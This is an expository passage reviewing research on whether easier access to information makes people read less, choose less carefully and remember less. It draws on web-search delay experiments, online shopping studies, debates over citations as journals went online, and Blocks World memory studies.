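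The theory can account for some of this. If sources repeat each other, moving on yields less than it seems to, so a searcher who notices should stay longer with her current source. Where understanding comes late in a text, as it does in a proof, the yield rises towards the end instead of declining, so the searcher should either read the whole text or not start it, regardless of how easy access is.

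Faster access can still make a long source not worth starting. Suppose a chapter takes an hour to read and is worth 200 units. When sources are ten minutes apart, the average yield in the square-root example is 73 units per hour, so under the diet model the chapter is worth reading. When they are six seconds apart, the average is 735, and the chapter is no longer worth reading. Skipping it is the right choice if 735 units gathered from 300 pages are worth more than the chapter. But if those units are mostly names, dates and definitions, and the chapter explains how they fit together, a searcher who skips it may understand less despite collecting more information.

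Pirolli and Card recognised that the value of information depends on the larger task it is needed for, such as choosing a graduate school or writing a paper. A unit could therefore, in principle, stand for an improvement in the finished paper. But then the gain from a source would depend on what the searcher had already read and how well she could connect the two, and no simple curve of units against seconds would describe it. Researchers who want to know whether shorter reading leads to shallower learning have to test what people understood, because people could find more relevant documents while understanding less.

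## Experiments that made searching cheaper or dearer

Unlike search logs, experiments can test whether easy access makes people read less. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, make searching take more effort in some groups than in others, and compare what they do.

### Waiting for each page

In *Information Search on the Web*, Taylor and Dennis (2006) used a slow website to make searching take longer. They asked 123 students to choose the best of 20 fictitious digital cameras for a department with set requirements. Each camera had its own page listing 16 features, and the instructions gave each feature a weight to show how much it mattered. Four features, including resolution, had a weight of 70, and four others, including audio recording, had a weight of 5. The remaining eight fell in between.

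Students began on a home page with links to the cameras. When they clicked on one, its details appeared immediately for one group and after 4, 7 or 11 seconds for the others. The delay applied each time they opened a camera's page, even one they had already seen, but they could then read the whole page without waiting again. Going back to the home page was always instant. Students wrote the facts they wanted to use on a paper worksheet. In each group, the student who found the right camera fastest won $50.

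Most earlier experiments put all the information in a single grid, where every fact took about the same effort to get. When that effort rose, people usually looked at less. Taylor and Dennis expected a different result on a website, because the delay made it harder to move between pages but no harder to read them. In line with the foraging model, they predicted that students would open fewer pages and take more from each. They also reasoned that someone who leaves a page too soon may have to wait again to return, so it makes sense to collect more on the first visit.

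Taylor and Dennis ran a second version with 138 other students and the same 20 cameras, but with a page for each feature instead of each camera. The page on optical zoom, for example, listed the zoom of all 20 cameras. The home page grouped the 16 features by importance, so students could skip unimportant information by not opening its page. This version had no 4-second group.

| | No delay | 4 seconds | 7 seconds | 11 seconds |
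|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera pages: pages opened, of 20 | 20.0 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 18.5 |
| Camera pages: facts recorded per page | 7.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 11.6 |
| Camera pages: facts recorded in total | 145 | 137 | 137 | 167 |
| Camera pages: chose the right camera | 74% | 87% | 93% | 90% |
| Feature pages: pages opened, of 16 | 14.7 | – | 13.8 | 14.6 |
| Feature pages: facts recorded per page | 10.0 | – | 9.7 | 12.7 |
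| Feature pages: facts recorded in total | 148 | – | 137 | 185 |
| Feature pages: chose the right camera | 87% | – | 69% | 74% |

Taylor and Dennis found that students recorded more facts per page at 11 seconds in both versions, and that both differences were statistically significant. The number of pages opened changed less. The drop was statistically significant only with the camera pages, where the average student still opened more than 18 of the 20.

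The result for the camera pages is less secure than it looks. Each camera page held 16 facts, so no student should have averaged more than 16 per page. If all the averages had been between 0 and 16, their standard deviation, a measure of spread, could not have been much above 8. In the 11-second group it was 13.1. Unless that number is a misprint, some students must have recorded more facts than were on the pages they were counted as opening. The computer log may have missed some page visits, which would make students appear to open fewer pages and take more from each, as the theory predicts.

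About four of the 30 students could have produced the whole drop to 18.5 pages, and the spread around that average, if they each skipped about twelve cameras and everyone else opened all 20. The rise in facts per page is also smaller if it is calculated by dividing the group's average total of 167 facts by its average of 18.5 pages. The result is about 9 facts per page instead of 11.6, because this method gives less weight to students who opened few pages.

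The feature pages give better evidence, because each page held 20 facts, the spread was plausible, and both ways of calculating the average give the same answer. Students who waited 11 seconds took about a quarter more information from each page than students who didn't wait, and they opened about as many pages, so the delay increased the total they collected by about a quarter. This supports the claim that people take less from each source when access is easy, but not the idea that they make up for it by visiting more sources. However, students opened nearly 15 of the 16 available pages, so they had little room to visit more.

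### Whether recording is reading

Taylor and Dennis counted what students wrote down, which may differ from what they read. A student who must wait 11 seconds to reopen a page has more reason to copy anything she might need later than one who can reopen it instantly, so she may copy more without having read the page more closely. Taylor and Dennis acknowledge that the worksheets can't show what students thought about.

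The time students spent on each page, excluding the delay, more closely measures how long they read. With an 11-second delay, this time was about a third longer on camera pages and 7% longer on feature pages than with no delay, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that a delay makes people extract more from a page, but it is uncertain whether they read for longer.

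Delays of 4 and 7 seconds had almost no effect on facts per page, although the foraging model predicts that each additional second of waiting makes people stay a little longer. Taylor and Dennis suggest that users ignore a delay until it passes a threshold, which was somewhere between 8 and 11 seconds in their experiments. If so, making a site faster would change how people read only when it brought the delay below that threshold. But a group of 30 or 50 students is too small to reveal a slight effect, so the change may have been gradual.

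Google had enough users to detect very slight effects. *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (2009), by Google engineer Jake Brutlag, describes tests that delayed search results by a fraction of a second. Users whose results came 400 milliseconds late made 0.44% fewer searches in the first three weeks and 0.76% fewer in the next three. They still searched slightly less than other users for some weeks after Google removed the delay. So even delays that people barely notice reduce how often they search. Brutlag's figures don't show whether those who searched less also read more of what they found.

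### The least important pages

The version with feature pages also tested whether delays made students more selective, because students knew before they clicked which pages mattered. Every student opened all four of the most important pages, whatever the delay. They opened 89% of the least important pages with no delay, 65% with a 7-second delay, and 82% with an 11-second delay.

This is direct evidence that people look less selectively when access is instant. Students apparently thought a page that barely mattered to the decision was worth opening when it took no time, but often not when they had to wait 7 seconds. The 11-second group fits this explanation less well. If waiting makes people choosier, the students who waited longest should have opened the fewest unimportant pages, but they opened only slightly fewer than students who didn't wait at all. Of the four unimportant pages, students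 opened an average of about 3.6 with no wait, 2.6 with a 7-second wait and 3.3 with an 11-second wait. Taylor and Dennis count their prediction as only partly supported.

The students also chose carefully which pages to read first. Of the first four pages that each student opened, 552 in all, 550 were about the most important features. Of the first twelve, nearly 1,500 in all, only 13 were about the least important features. Students without a delay usually opened those pages after seeing nearly everything else, so the pages took some time but did not replace better ones.

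That order helps explain why the result seems to contradict the diet model, which predicts that people will ignore poor sources when good ones are easy to reach. The model assumes that more good sources are always available. Here there were only four very important pages, and a student who had read them could move on to less important ones or stop. With no delay, continuing took little time. On the web, people rarely run out of good pages on a popular topic, but a searcher with an unusual question may soon be in the same position as these students.

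The delay did not clearly affect which camera students chose. Students with no delay chose the right camera least often when they used camera pages and most often when they used feature pages, but neither pattern was statistically significant. Across both versions, about 60 of the 74 students with no delay and about 64 of the 80 who waited 11 seconds chose correctly, roughly 80% of each group. Taylor and Dennis point out that students could skip the least important features and still find the best camera, so the task was not very sensitive to shallow search.

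They suggest that web designers might deliberately use short delays, for example in online training, to make motivated users study each page more thoroughly. But satisfaction was lower with an 11-second delay than with no delay, by 20% in one version and 13% in the other. The students also had no other site to go to. On the open web, many people would probably leave a slow training site for a fast one.

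### Making queries harder to enter

Researchers can make sources harder to reach by adding a delay, or they can make queries harder to enter. Leif Azzopardi's earlier economic model predicts that when a query takes more effort, people will make fewer queries and examine more documents for each. *How Query Cost Affects Search Behavior* (2013), by Azzopardi, Diane Kelly and Kathy Brennan, tested this by randomly assigning 36 undergraduates to one of three search interfaces. One had an ordinary search box. Another had a structured form that took more physical effort to fill in. The third offered suggested queries that students could click on, so it should have required the least effort.

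Students who used the form made 19.4 queries on average and examined 4.7 documents per query. Those with the ordinary box made 35.0 queries and examined 1.6 documents per query. The difference is in the direction the model predicted. In the model, the number of documents worth examining rises in proportion to the effort of a query, so to account for the difference, a query on the form would have had to take about three times as much effort as one in the box, relative to examining a document. The students with the form also went further down the lists of results and spent longer thinking about their initial queries.

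However, the form may have done more than add effort. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate that students with the form examined 91 documents in total, compared with 56 for students with the ordinary box. The model predicts no such difference between people who put in the same total effort. Students with the form also saved more relevant documents and rated their queries as more successful. Perhaps the form made them think and so write better queries, and they opened more documents because more of the results were worth opening. If so, they stayed on the same list partly because the results were better, and not only because another query took effort.

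Students who had suggested queries did not show the pattern expected if suggestions made querying easiest, which was to make the most queries and examine the fewest documents for each. This is probably because clicking a suggestion saves typing, but the student first has to read the suggestions, work out what each would find, and decide whether any is better than the query she had in mind. That may well take more mental effort than typing two or three words. An interface that looks easier therefore does not always reduce the effort of getting information.

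The experiment was small, with 12 students per interface, but another one supports its result. In 2012, Fujikawa, Joho and Nakayama limited the number of queries people could make, and found that they took more care over their queries and examined the results more thoroughly. Unlike an increase in the effort each query takes, a limit can't be overcome by working harder. But it has the same effect on the decision to leave a list of results, because it makes each remaining query more valuable.

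The query and page-delay results concern different kinds of depth. The students with the search form went further down a list, while the students who waited for pages took more from each page. In both cases, people got more out of what was in front of them when it became harder to move on. The first step of the argument needs this pattern, although neither experiment used texts that took long to read or understand.

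### When easier search improved choices

To measure selectivity, researchers need to know which sources or options are good. This is difficult for articles but easier for products, because researchers can ask shoppers what they want or let them try what they bought. Some of the best evidence on the second step therefore comes from studies of online shopping.

In *Wine Online* (2000), John Lynch and Dan Ariely had people spend their own money on wine from two competing online shops. They varied how easy it was to find prices, learn about the wines' quality, and compare the two shops. When all three were easy, people enjoyed the shopping more and chose wines they liked better when they later tasted them. Two months later, they were also more likely to want to keep using the service. When information about quality was easy to get, people cared less about the price of wines sold by only one shop.

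So these shoppers became choosier in a useful sense, because they paid more attention to the differences between wines. Easier access to information about each wine probably helped more than easier access to the wines themselves would have. A shopper who can quickly call up a hundred bottles but learns only what is on their labels has no better basis for choosing than before.

*Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments* (Häubl and Trifts, 2000) tested two tools in a simulated online shop. A recommendation agent gave shoppers a personal list of products based on how important they said each feature was and the minimum they would accept. A comparison table let them put selected products side by side and sort them by any feature. With the agent, shoppers searched less, seriously considered fewer but better products, and made better final choices. The table also led them to consider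 fewer but better products, and it improved their decisions on some measures.

These results fit the diet model well. The agent made good products easy to find, and shoppers spent less time on poor ones. The results also show that people can search less because they are being more selective.

But the shoppers had to tell the agent what they wanted, and the products had features it could compare. A shopper who wants a tent for four people can say so before she has seen any tents. A student who is new to a subject often doesn't know what would make one explanation better than another, so she would find it much harder to tell an agent what to look for.

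### Searching too far down a ranked list

Easier search can also lead people to worse choices when the options are already well ordered. Kristin Diehl showed this in *When Two Rights Make a Wrong* (2005), a study of shoppers who chose from lists that ranked products by how well they were likely to suit each person. When search was easier, shoppers went further down the list, considered products that were worse on average, and made worse choices.

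To see how this can happen, suppose the first product on a list is worth 90 points to a shopper, the second 88, the third 86, and so on. The first five are worth 86 on average and the first fifteen 76. A shopper who judged every product perfectly would still choose the first after looking at all fifteen. But people misjudge products, and every mediocre product they consider is another one they may choose by mistake. In the extreme case where they choose at random from what they have seen, looking at fifteen products instead of five lowers the value of their choice by 10 points on average.

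If the same products were in random order, going further down the list would not lower the average quality of the products seen, and it would raise the chance of finding a very good one. This difference in order explains much of the apparent conflict between Diehl and the earlier studies. More searching helps when shoppers have to find the good options themselves, but it can do harm when the list already starts with them. Likewise, looking only at the first ten links may have protected users of early search engines from worse pages further down, if the engine ranked pages well.

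Whether stopping a search early helps or harms people depends on the ranking. Dellaert and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Architecture for Healthier Insurance Decisions*, studied ordered lists of health insurance plans that were also split, so that the plans at the top stood apart from the others. When the best plans were at the top, the split led people to concentrate on them. When they were not, it discouraged people from searching further and could keep them from finding the best plans.

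Longer lists can also put people off buying. *The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* reports a field experiment with 1.6 million users of an online shop, in which the number of personalized product recommendations varied. As the number grew, people at first became more likely to buy a recommended product, then less likely. This does not show that longer lists made people choose poorly, since buying nothing isn't necessarily a bad decision. But it is evidence against the assumption that people will look at more whenever a site offers more.

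### When only some information becomes easier to find

In all of these shopping experiments, researchers studied only a shop or task that they controlled or observed for a short time. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Do Reductions in Search Costs for Partial Information...*, instead studied a change that the review site Yelp made for its own reasons. In August 2015, Yelp introduced an AI feature that sorted the photographs in its restaurant reviews into categories. This helped users find the pictures they wanted more quickly, but it didn't help them find information in the written reviews.

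Jiang and colleagues matched restaurants on Yelp with restaurants on TripAdvisor, a rival site, and compared how the quality of diners' decisions changed on each after Yelp introduced a new feature. If the two sites would otherwise have followed the same trend, any additional change on Yelp must have come from the feature. They found that it made decisions worse. They also used a language-processing program to analyse diners' complaints, and concluded that the main problem was service. After the change, diners seemed to know less beforehand about a restaurant's service, which the written reviews described but the photographs didn't show.

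Jiang and colleagues explain this by describing people as "cognitive misers", who save mental effort where they can. Diners paid more attention to the information that had become easier to get and less to the rest. The written reviews were no harder to read than before, but they now took even more effort relative to the photographs. Azzopardi's model also depends on relative effort.

This is probably the strongest evidence from ordinary life that easier access can make people worse informed about something that matters to them, though it is less certain than a randomized experiment would be. Yelp's users may have changed in ways that TripAdvisor's did not. Attractive photographs could also have raised diners' hopes, so that they complained about service they would once have put up with. In that case, their disappointment would not show that they had read less about the restaurant beforehand.

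Yelp also made only one kind of information easier to get. Lynch and Ariely's shoppers chose best when prices, information about quality, and comparisons between shops were all easy to get, so no one kind could crowd out the others. A search tool could affect a student much as Yelp affected its users if it made the conclusions of studies quick to find but left their methods in the full text. She might collect many conclusions and know little about how far to trust any of them. None of these experiments tested that, but the worry is more specific than the general one about easy access, and it suggests making the neglected information easy to find as well.

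### How well the first two steps hold

Experiments give fairly good support to the first step, that easier access leads people to read each source less, if reading means how much they take from a page or a list. The effect appeared with page delays and with harder queries, as theory predicts. But the samples were small, and some of the effect of the search form may have come from better queries. The support is much weaker if reading means close attention to a text. Nobody in these experiments had to follow a long argument, and the only experiment that timed how long people stayed on a page found differences that could have been due to chance.

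The second step, that easier access makes people less selective, does not always hold. Students opened more unimportant pages when opening them took no time, and Diehl's shoppers went too far down a good list, but wine buyers and users of the recommendation agent chose better when search became easier. The effect seems to depend on whether the tool makes good options easier to recognise or only makes all options easier to open. Early search engines opened up millions of pages and also ranked them, so there is no simple answer to whether they made people more or less selective than a library did.

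None of these studies measured learning. Taylor and Dennis came closest to showing how people used the information they gathered, and found that students who collected a quarter more of it chose no better. This is only mildly reassuring, because a student picking a camera needs just enough information to see that one is better than the others. A student who wants to understand how cameras work may keep benefiting from further reading well past that point, and no test in these experiments would have detected that benefit.

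## Whether online journals narrowed scholarship

Researchers have more reason to read closely than students choosing a camera in an experiment. Reading is a large part of their training and work, and a reviewer may notice an important article they missed. If easy access makes even researchers search carelessly, it probably affects other people too. Researchers' reference lists also go back to long before the web, so unlike search logs, they can be used to compare habits before and after it.

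The sociologist James Evans (2008), in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, used papers' reference lists to study what happened when journals went online. He built a database of 34 million articles by combining citation indexes for about 6,000 prominent journals with a directory that had recorded since 1998 which journals were online and how far back their online issues went.

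Evans found that as more back issues came online, authors cited fewer distinct articles, and the ones they cited were newer. Journals that went online early may have differed from the rest, so he compared each journal, and each subfield, only with itself as more of its back issues became available. He also accounted for the general growth in citations over the years and for the length of the citing articles and their reference lists.

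| What Evans measured | Extra back issues online | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of cited articles | 15 years, free and commercial | from 5.6 years to under 4.5 |
| Different articles cited per year, in a journal | 5 years, free and commercial | from 600 to 200 |
| Different articles cited per year, in a subfield | 5 years, free and commercial | from 25,000 to 15,000 |
| Different journals cited per year, in a subfield | 5 years, free and commercial | from 19 to 16 |
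| Concentration of citations within a journal | 10 years, commercial only | from 0.088 to 0.105 |

These figures are a statistical model's predictions for an average journal or subfield, not changes that Evans saw in a particular one. Evans measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which squares each article's share of the citations and adds up the results. It is 1 if a single article gets every citation and 0.1 if ten articles get equal shares. The predicted rise is equivalent to going from about eleven equally cited articles to nine and a half.

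Couzin (2008) points out in *Survey Finds Citations Growing Narrower as Journals Move Online* that a journal did not necessarily receive fewer citations in total. Evans measured how widely a whole field spread its citations, not how many sources each researcher used. Ten researchers who each cite 30 articles can together cite 300 different articles or the same 30. Evans worried that researchers were all turning to the same few sources, whereas the worry about web search was that people would flit between too many.

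Evans thought print had protected researchers from this narrowing because its indexes were poor. Someone looking for an article in a bound volume had to pass many others, some of them old or only loosely related, and might find one useful. An online search led straight to the relevant articles, and researchers could see from the links between articles what their colleagues already considered important. Evans had no records of anyone browsing, so his explanation of the citations is a guess.

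Even if Evans was right about the narrowing, easy access may not have caused it. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Online Journal Paradox* (2008), the former science librarian Phil Davis blamed the tools that came with online access, such as ranking by relevance or citation count. An unranked archive would make articles just as easy to open without steering readers to the same ones. Evans's comparison of free and commercial access doesn't show whether access or the tools were responsible. Each extra year of free back issues was associated with 14% fewer distinct articles being cited, but free access slightly lowered the concentration of citations within journals, while commercial access raised it.

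### The trend and the effect

Within months, the Montreal information scientists Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008) reported the opposite result in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*. They counted the citations to 27 million papers. In 1990, the most-cited 24% of medical papers received 80% of the citations to medical papers within two years of publication. By 2005, it took 33% of papers to reach 80%. The share of papers needed also rose from 23% to 28% in the natural sciences and engineering, and from 19% to 28% in the social sciences. Only the humanities showed no trend.

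Researchers were citing older work too. Gingras, Larivière and Archambault reported in a 2009 letter to *Science*, *Literature Citations in the Internet Era*, that the median age of references in science and engineering rose from 4.5 years in 1955 to more than 7 in 2004.

Evans replied that he had found the same trends, with authors citing more different articles every year, but he claimed that they would have cited even more if the journals had stayed in print only. Larivière and colleagues had measured the rise in the total, whereas Evans tried to estimate how much going online had reduced it. Suppose that authors cite 500 different articles from each of two journals. A few years later, they cite 700 from the one that stayed in print and 600 from the one that went online. The total has risen from 1,000 to 1,300, but it might have reached 1,400 if both journals had stayed in print.

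Larivière and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't include which journals were online, but they argue that most were by then, so a strong effect should have been visible in the totals. This is a good argument against an effect as large as the one Evans reported. He estimated that, for articles published in the previous year, each extra year of back issues online reduced the number cited by 9%, or nearly 40% over five years. But 80% of the medical papers published in 2005 were cited within two years. Even if all of that year's papers would otherwise have been cited, the loss could be no more than a fifth. This check is rough because the two counts cover different lengths of time, but it makes a 40% loss hard to believe.

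The totals don't show that online access broadened scholarship either. Concentration in the sciences and medicine began to fall around 1990, before most journals were online, so something else must have started it. The Herfindahl index also falls automatically as a field grows. If the number of articles sharing the citations equally rises from 100 to 200, the index falls from 0.01 to 0.005, even if nobody changes how they choose what to cite.

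Different measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose that two articles out of ten receive five citations each and the rest receive none. The next year, one article receives seven and three others receive one each. Twice as many articles are now cited, but the Herfindahl index, which measures concentration, rises from 0.50 to 0.52. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, examined how such choices affect the long-term trend and found that citations had become more scattered, mainly because fewer articles went uncited. They attributed this to the growing importance of research from Asia and Europe. However, the choice of measure does not fully explain the dispute with Evans, because Larivière and colleagues also calculated his index and found that it had fallen.

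### Separating access from age

Evans's estimate depends on how often a journal would have been cited if it had not gone online, which is difficult to know. Citations to an article usually rise for some years and then decline, and journals put articles online at particular ages and in particular years, so a careless comparison can mistake the effects of age for the effects of access.

The economists McCabe and Snyder (2015), in *Does Online Availability Increase Citations?*, tried to separate the two using 100 economics and business journals. For example, the online archive JSTOR released the *American Economic Review*'s volumes from 1956 to 1989 all at once in 1996. The 1956 volume had turned 39 in 1995, when it was available only in print, and the 1957 volume turned 39 in 1996, when it was on JSTOR. They could compare how often each was cited at that age, and use volumes of other journals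 not yet on JSTOR to account for what else changed between the two years.

Online access appeared to increase citations by about 300% in the typical comparison that did not account for quality. When McCabe and Snyder compared each volume only with itself, the increase fell to 5%. When they also accounted for age, it fell to 1%, which they could not distinguish from zero. JSTOR was an exception, as doubling the number of subscribing libraries raised citations by about 10%.

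These figures are for total citations, which could stay the same while becoming more concentrated. But McCabe and Snyder also found that the JSTOR gains went to both famous and obscure articles, and that more of the older articles received at least one citation. They suggest that Evans found the opposite because he assumed one time trend for all journals and did not account for how citations to each volume change with age. When they tested a similar model on their own data, it produced effects of online access as high as 61%, well above their own estimates.

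McCabe and Snyder's study is the most serious challenge to Evans because it addresses his question about cause rather than a question about trends. But it covers only leading journals in one area. Open Access News' *Online researchers have access to more articles but cite fewer* (2008) quotes a press release on Evans's study that described the narrowing as strongest in the life sciences and less noticeable in business and law. McCabe and Snyder may therefore have studied a field where there was less narrowing.

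### Older and less famous articles

Engineers at Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, published two studies in 2014 that also seem to contradict Evans. In *On the Shoulders of Giants*, Verstak, Acharya and colleagues (2014) found that 36% of citations in 2013 were to articles at least ten years old, up from about 28% in 1990. This share rose even though the number of articles published each year had nearly tripled, giving researchers far more new work to cite. The share grew about twice as much after 2002, when most old journals went online, as it had before.

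In *Rise of the Rest*, Acharya, Verstak and colleagues (2014) called the ten most-cited journals in each field "elite" and found that the share of citations going to all other journals rose from 27% in 1995 to 47% in 2013. This is weaker evidence against narrowing than it looks, because the number of elite journals stayed at ten while the literature grew. Ten journals could lose much of their share even if researchers were as drawn to famous journals as ever.

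Google had an interest in showing that its product helped scholarship, but Martín-Martín, Orduña-Malea and colleagues (2015), in *Reviving the past*, found much the same growth in old citations using a different data source. What the growth means is less clear. *Back to the past* (2016) suggests that Google Scholar partly caused the growth, because it ranks highly cited articles first and users tend not to look beyond the first page. Articles need time to collect citations, so the ones at the top are often old. If this is right, researchers may be citing older work because they are all following the same signals, which is close to what worried Evans.

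### What citations reveal about reading

Scientists can read more widely even if they cite a narrower range of work. Couzin's article also describes surveys of thousands of scientists by Carol Tenopir and Donald King. By 2008, scientists were reading at least one article a year from each of 23 journals, up from 13 in the late 1970s, and they were also reading older articles. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that scientists searched more broadly as access became easier.

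Davis and others at Cornell separated reading from citing more directly in an experiment. They made randomly chosen articles in physiology journals free and kept the rest behind a subscription for a year. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Virtually Invisible*, people read the free articles much more often but did not cite them more. The extra readers may have been students, doctors or others who don't write papers, or researchers who looked at an article and decided it wasn't useful.

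Researchers also cite articles that they have not read. Stevan Harnad, in *Are Online and Free Online Access Broadening or Narrowing Research?*, suspects that some used to cite work after reading only its title and abstract because their library didn't have the full text. He argues that with better access they can read more articles and cite only the best. A researcher who commented on Davis's article in The Scholarly Kitchen wrote that they used to cite some papers because everyone else did, but now that journals were online they took the time to read an article before citing it.

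A shorter or more uniform list of citations can therefore come from better selection as well as from herding. The diet model predicts better selection, since people should skip marginal articles once good ones are easy to find. K. Brad Wray similarly suggested in another letter to *Science* that scientists might simply be spending less time on irrelevant work. Evans replied that nobody had shown that online access improved researchers' judgement. Citation counts couldn't settle the disagreement, because they don't show why an author chose an article or how closely they read it.

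### AI tools and the range of topics

Evans also co-authored a recent study of AI and narrowing in science, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The team posted a first version in December 2024, and *Nature* published the final one, with data from 1980 to 2025, in 2026. They examined 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. It identified 310,957, or 0.75%.

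Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it also became research project leaders about 1.4 years sooner. But papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues measured this by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and calculating how widely the points in each sample of papers were spread. The typical spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. The researchers also associated AI with a 22% drop in scientists' engagement with one another.

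AI papers covered 4.63% less ground than other papers, but the change across science as a whole must have been much smaller, because fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI. The comparison also does not prove that AI caused the difference. Scientists who took up AI may already have been more productive, although their advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists who had started from similar positions.

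The study also covers AI used throughout research, not only in literature searches. Most of the period it covers came before chatbots, and the common methods included programs that classify data or recognise images. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data, whereas Evans's earlier explanation was about search and links. They describe their results for the newest generative systems as preliminary.

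Some AI tools may have the opposite effect. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with a known structure. The new information gave scientists a reason to study proteins they had previously neglected.

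## Access cost and memory

Easy access to information may change how much people remember of what they read, as well as what they choose to read. Someone who can look up a fact again in a second has little reason to memorise it. Psychologists have studied this by varying either how long people had to wait before they could look at information again or whether they expected to have it later at all.

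### Looking again or remembering

A parent assembling a toy can memorise the instructions, or she can read one line, do that step, and look at the sheet again. *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis* (Gray, Sims and colleagues, 2006) uses this example to introduce a theory set out in *Soft constraints in interactive behavior* (Gray and Fu, 2004). Hard constraints determine what a person can do in a situation, and soft constraints make some of the possible ways of doing it more likely than others. The main soft constraint is time. In steps that last from a third of a second to three seconds, people tend to choose whatever mix of looking, moving and remembering is fastest.

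In this theory, using memory takes time to memorise something and time to recall it, with a risk that forgetting will waste both. The rival minimum memory hypothesis holds that people avoid using memory even when looking again takes longer. Both theories predict that people will keep looking when looking is easy. But if Gray and Fu are right, even a short delay should make people memorise more.

People may also start to rely on memory before they have learned the information well. Gray and Fu had 72 students program a simulated video recorder for four television shows, repeating each until they got it right twice in a row. One group could always see the show's times, day and channel just below the recorder. A second group had to click a grey box to see each detail. A third group had to learn the details and pass a test on them before each attempt.

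The third group needed the fewest attempts. Students in the other groups could have checked every setting with a glance or a click, but they often trusted a half-learned detail and got it wrong. Gray and Fu estimate that recalling a weak memory takes half a second to a second, while moving the mouse to a box and clicking takes at least a second. The students who had to click seemed to need more attempts than those who only had to glance, but the difference was not statistically significant.

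### Copying coloured blocks

Most experiments on the theory use a copying task called Blocks World. In the version that Fu and Gray (2000), in *Memory versus Perceptual-Motor Tradeoffs in a Blocks World Task*, gave to 48 students, it works like this:

1. The screen has three windows. One shows a target pattern of coloured blocks on a four-by-four grid, one holds a supply of blocks, and one is an empty workspace. Grey covers hide all three, and only one can be open at a time.
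2. The participant uncovers the target and memorises the colour and position of one or more blocks.
3. She moves the mouse to the supply, picks a block of the right colour, and places it in the workspace.
4. She then places another block from memory or goes back to look at the target.
5. When she thinks the copy is complete, she presses a button. If it contains a mistake, she has to correct it before going on to the next pattern.

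Fu and Gray varied only the effort needed to uncover the target. One group held down a key, another moved the mouse into the window, and a third moved the mouse and then waited one second. The students who had to wait looked at the target less often, but for longer each time. They placed 58% of their blocks without first looking at the target again, compared with 33% for the students who used the key and 38% for those who only moved the mouse.

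In the last of their three experiments, Gray and colleagues used patterns of eight blocks and tested six delays, each on a different group of students.

| Delay before the target appeared | None | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.8 s | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the target per pattern | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Length of the first look, in seconds | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
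| Blocks placed correctly after the first look | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

These figures show why memorising saves time when there is a delay. With a 3.2-second delay, students looked 2.9 times per pattern and so waited about 9 seconds. If they had looked 5.6 times, like the students with no delay, they would have waited about 18. Their longer looks added only about 4.5 seconds in total, if every look lasted as long as the first. This is a rough estimate, because later looks may have been shorter. With no delay, the same extra study would have taken longer than the time it saved, which was only two or three mouse movements of about half a second each. Gray and colleagues tested the idea more carefully with a computer model that had a fallible memory and was designed only to minimise time, and its behaviour closely matched the students'.

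The change was gradual, unlike in Taylor and Dennis's camera experiment, where delays of 4 and 7 seconds had almost no effect on how many facts students took from each page. One likely reason is that Taylor and Dennis's students had a worksheet, so they could write a fact down and not have to reopen the page. The students copying blocks could avoid another wait only by relying on memory.

Physical distance seems to affect how much people memorise, as on-screen delays do. In *Acquisition vs. Memorization Trade-Offs Are Modulated by Walking Distance and Pattern Complexity*, participants had to walk to see the pattern they were copying. How much they memorised depended on how far they had to walk and how complex the pattern was.

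### What people remembered and what it cost them

Placing more blocks after one look shows that people held more in mind for a few seconds. Researchers gave them surprise memory tests to find out whether they still remembered the pattern after copying it. In *Influencing cognitive strategy by manipulating information access*, Waldron, Morgan and colleagues (2007) found that people remembered a pattern better when they had to move the mouse and wait a second to see it. In a simple flight simulation, people also remembered the locations of sites better when the information temporarily disappeared from the screen.

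Morgan and colleagues ran a larger series of experiments with patterns of ten blocks. In the second experiment, one group could always see the target, another had to move the mouse to see it, and a third also had to wait 2.5 seconds. After the thirtieth pattern, the researchers unexpectedly asked everyone to rebuild it from memory. The table shows the results for students who worked without interruptions, twelve in each group.

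| | Always visible | Mouse movement | Mouse movement and 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks recalled, of 10 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Seconds to copy a pattern | 22.8 | 37.7 | 54.0 |
| Seconds without the waiting and extra mouse movements | 22.8 | 36.0 | 42.2 |
| Blocks misplaced per pattern | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Students who could always see the target remembered almost nothing of a pattern they had just copied. Those who had to wait to see it remembered nearly eight times as much, but took more than twice as long and made more mistakes. Waiting and extra mouse movements account for only about 12 of the 31 extra seconds, and students probably spent much of the rest memorising and recalling the pattern. The first experiment gave a similar result with a one-second delay. Copying took 25.5 seconds when the target was visible, 35.6 when students had to move the mouse, and 45.7 when they also had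 to wait.

Fu and Gray also found that students made more mistakes with a delay, 0.68 per pattern compared with 0.41 for those who used the key, although students corrected most of them. But in this experiment, the extra time disappeared once Fu and Gray subtracted the delay. The two results are compatible because even Fu and Gray's fastest group had to uncover the target, while Morgan and colleagues compared the delay with a target that was always in view.

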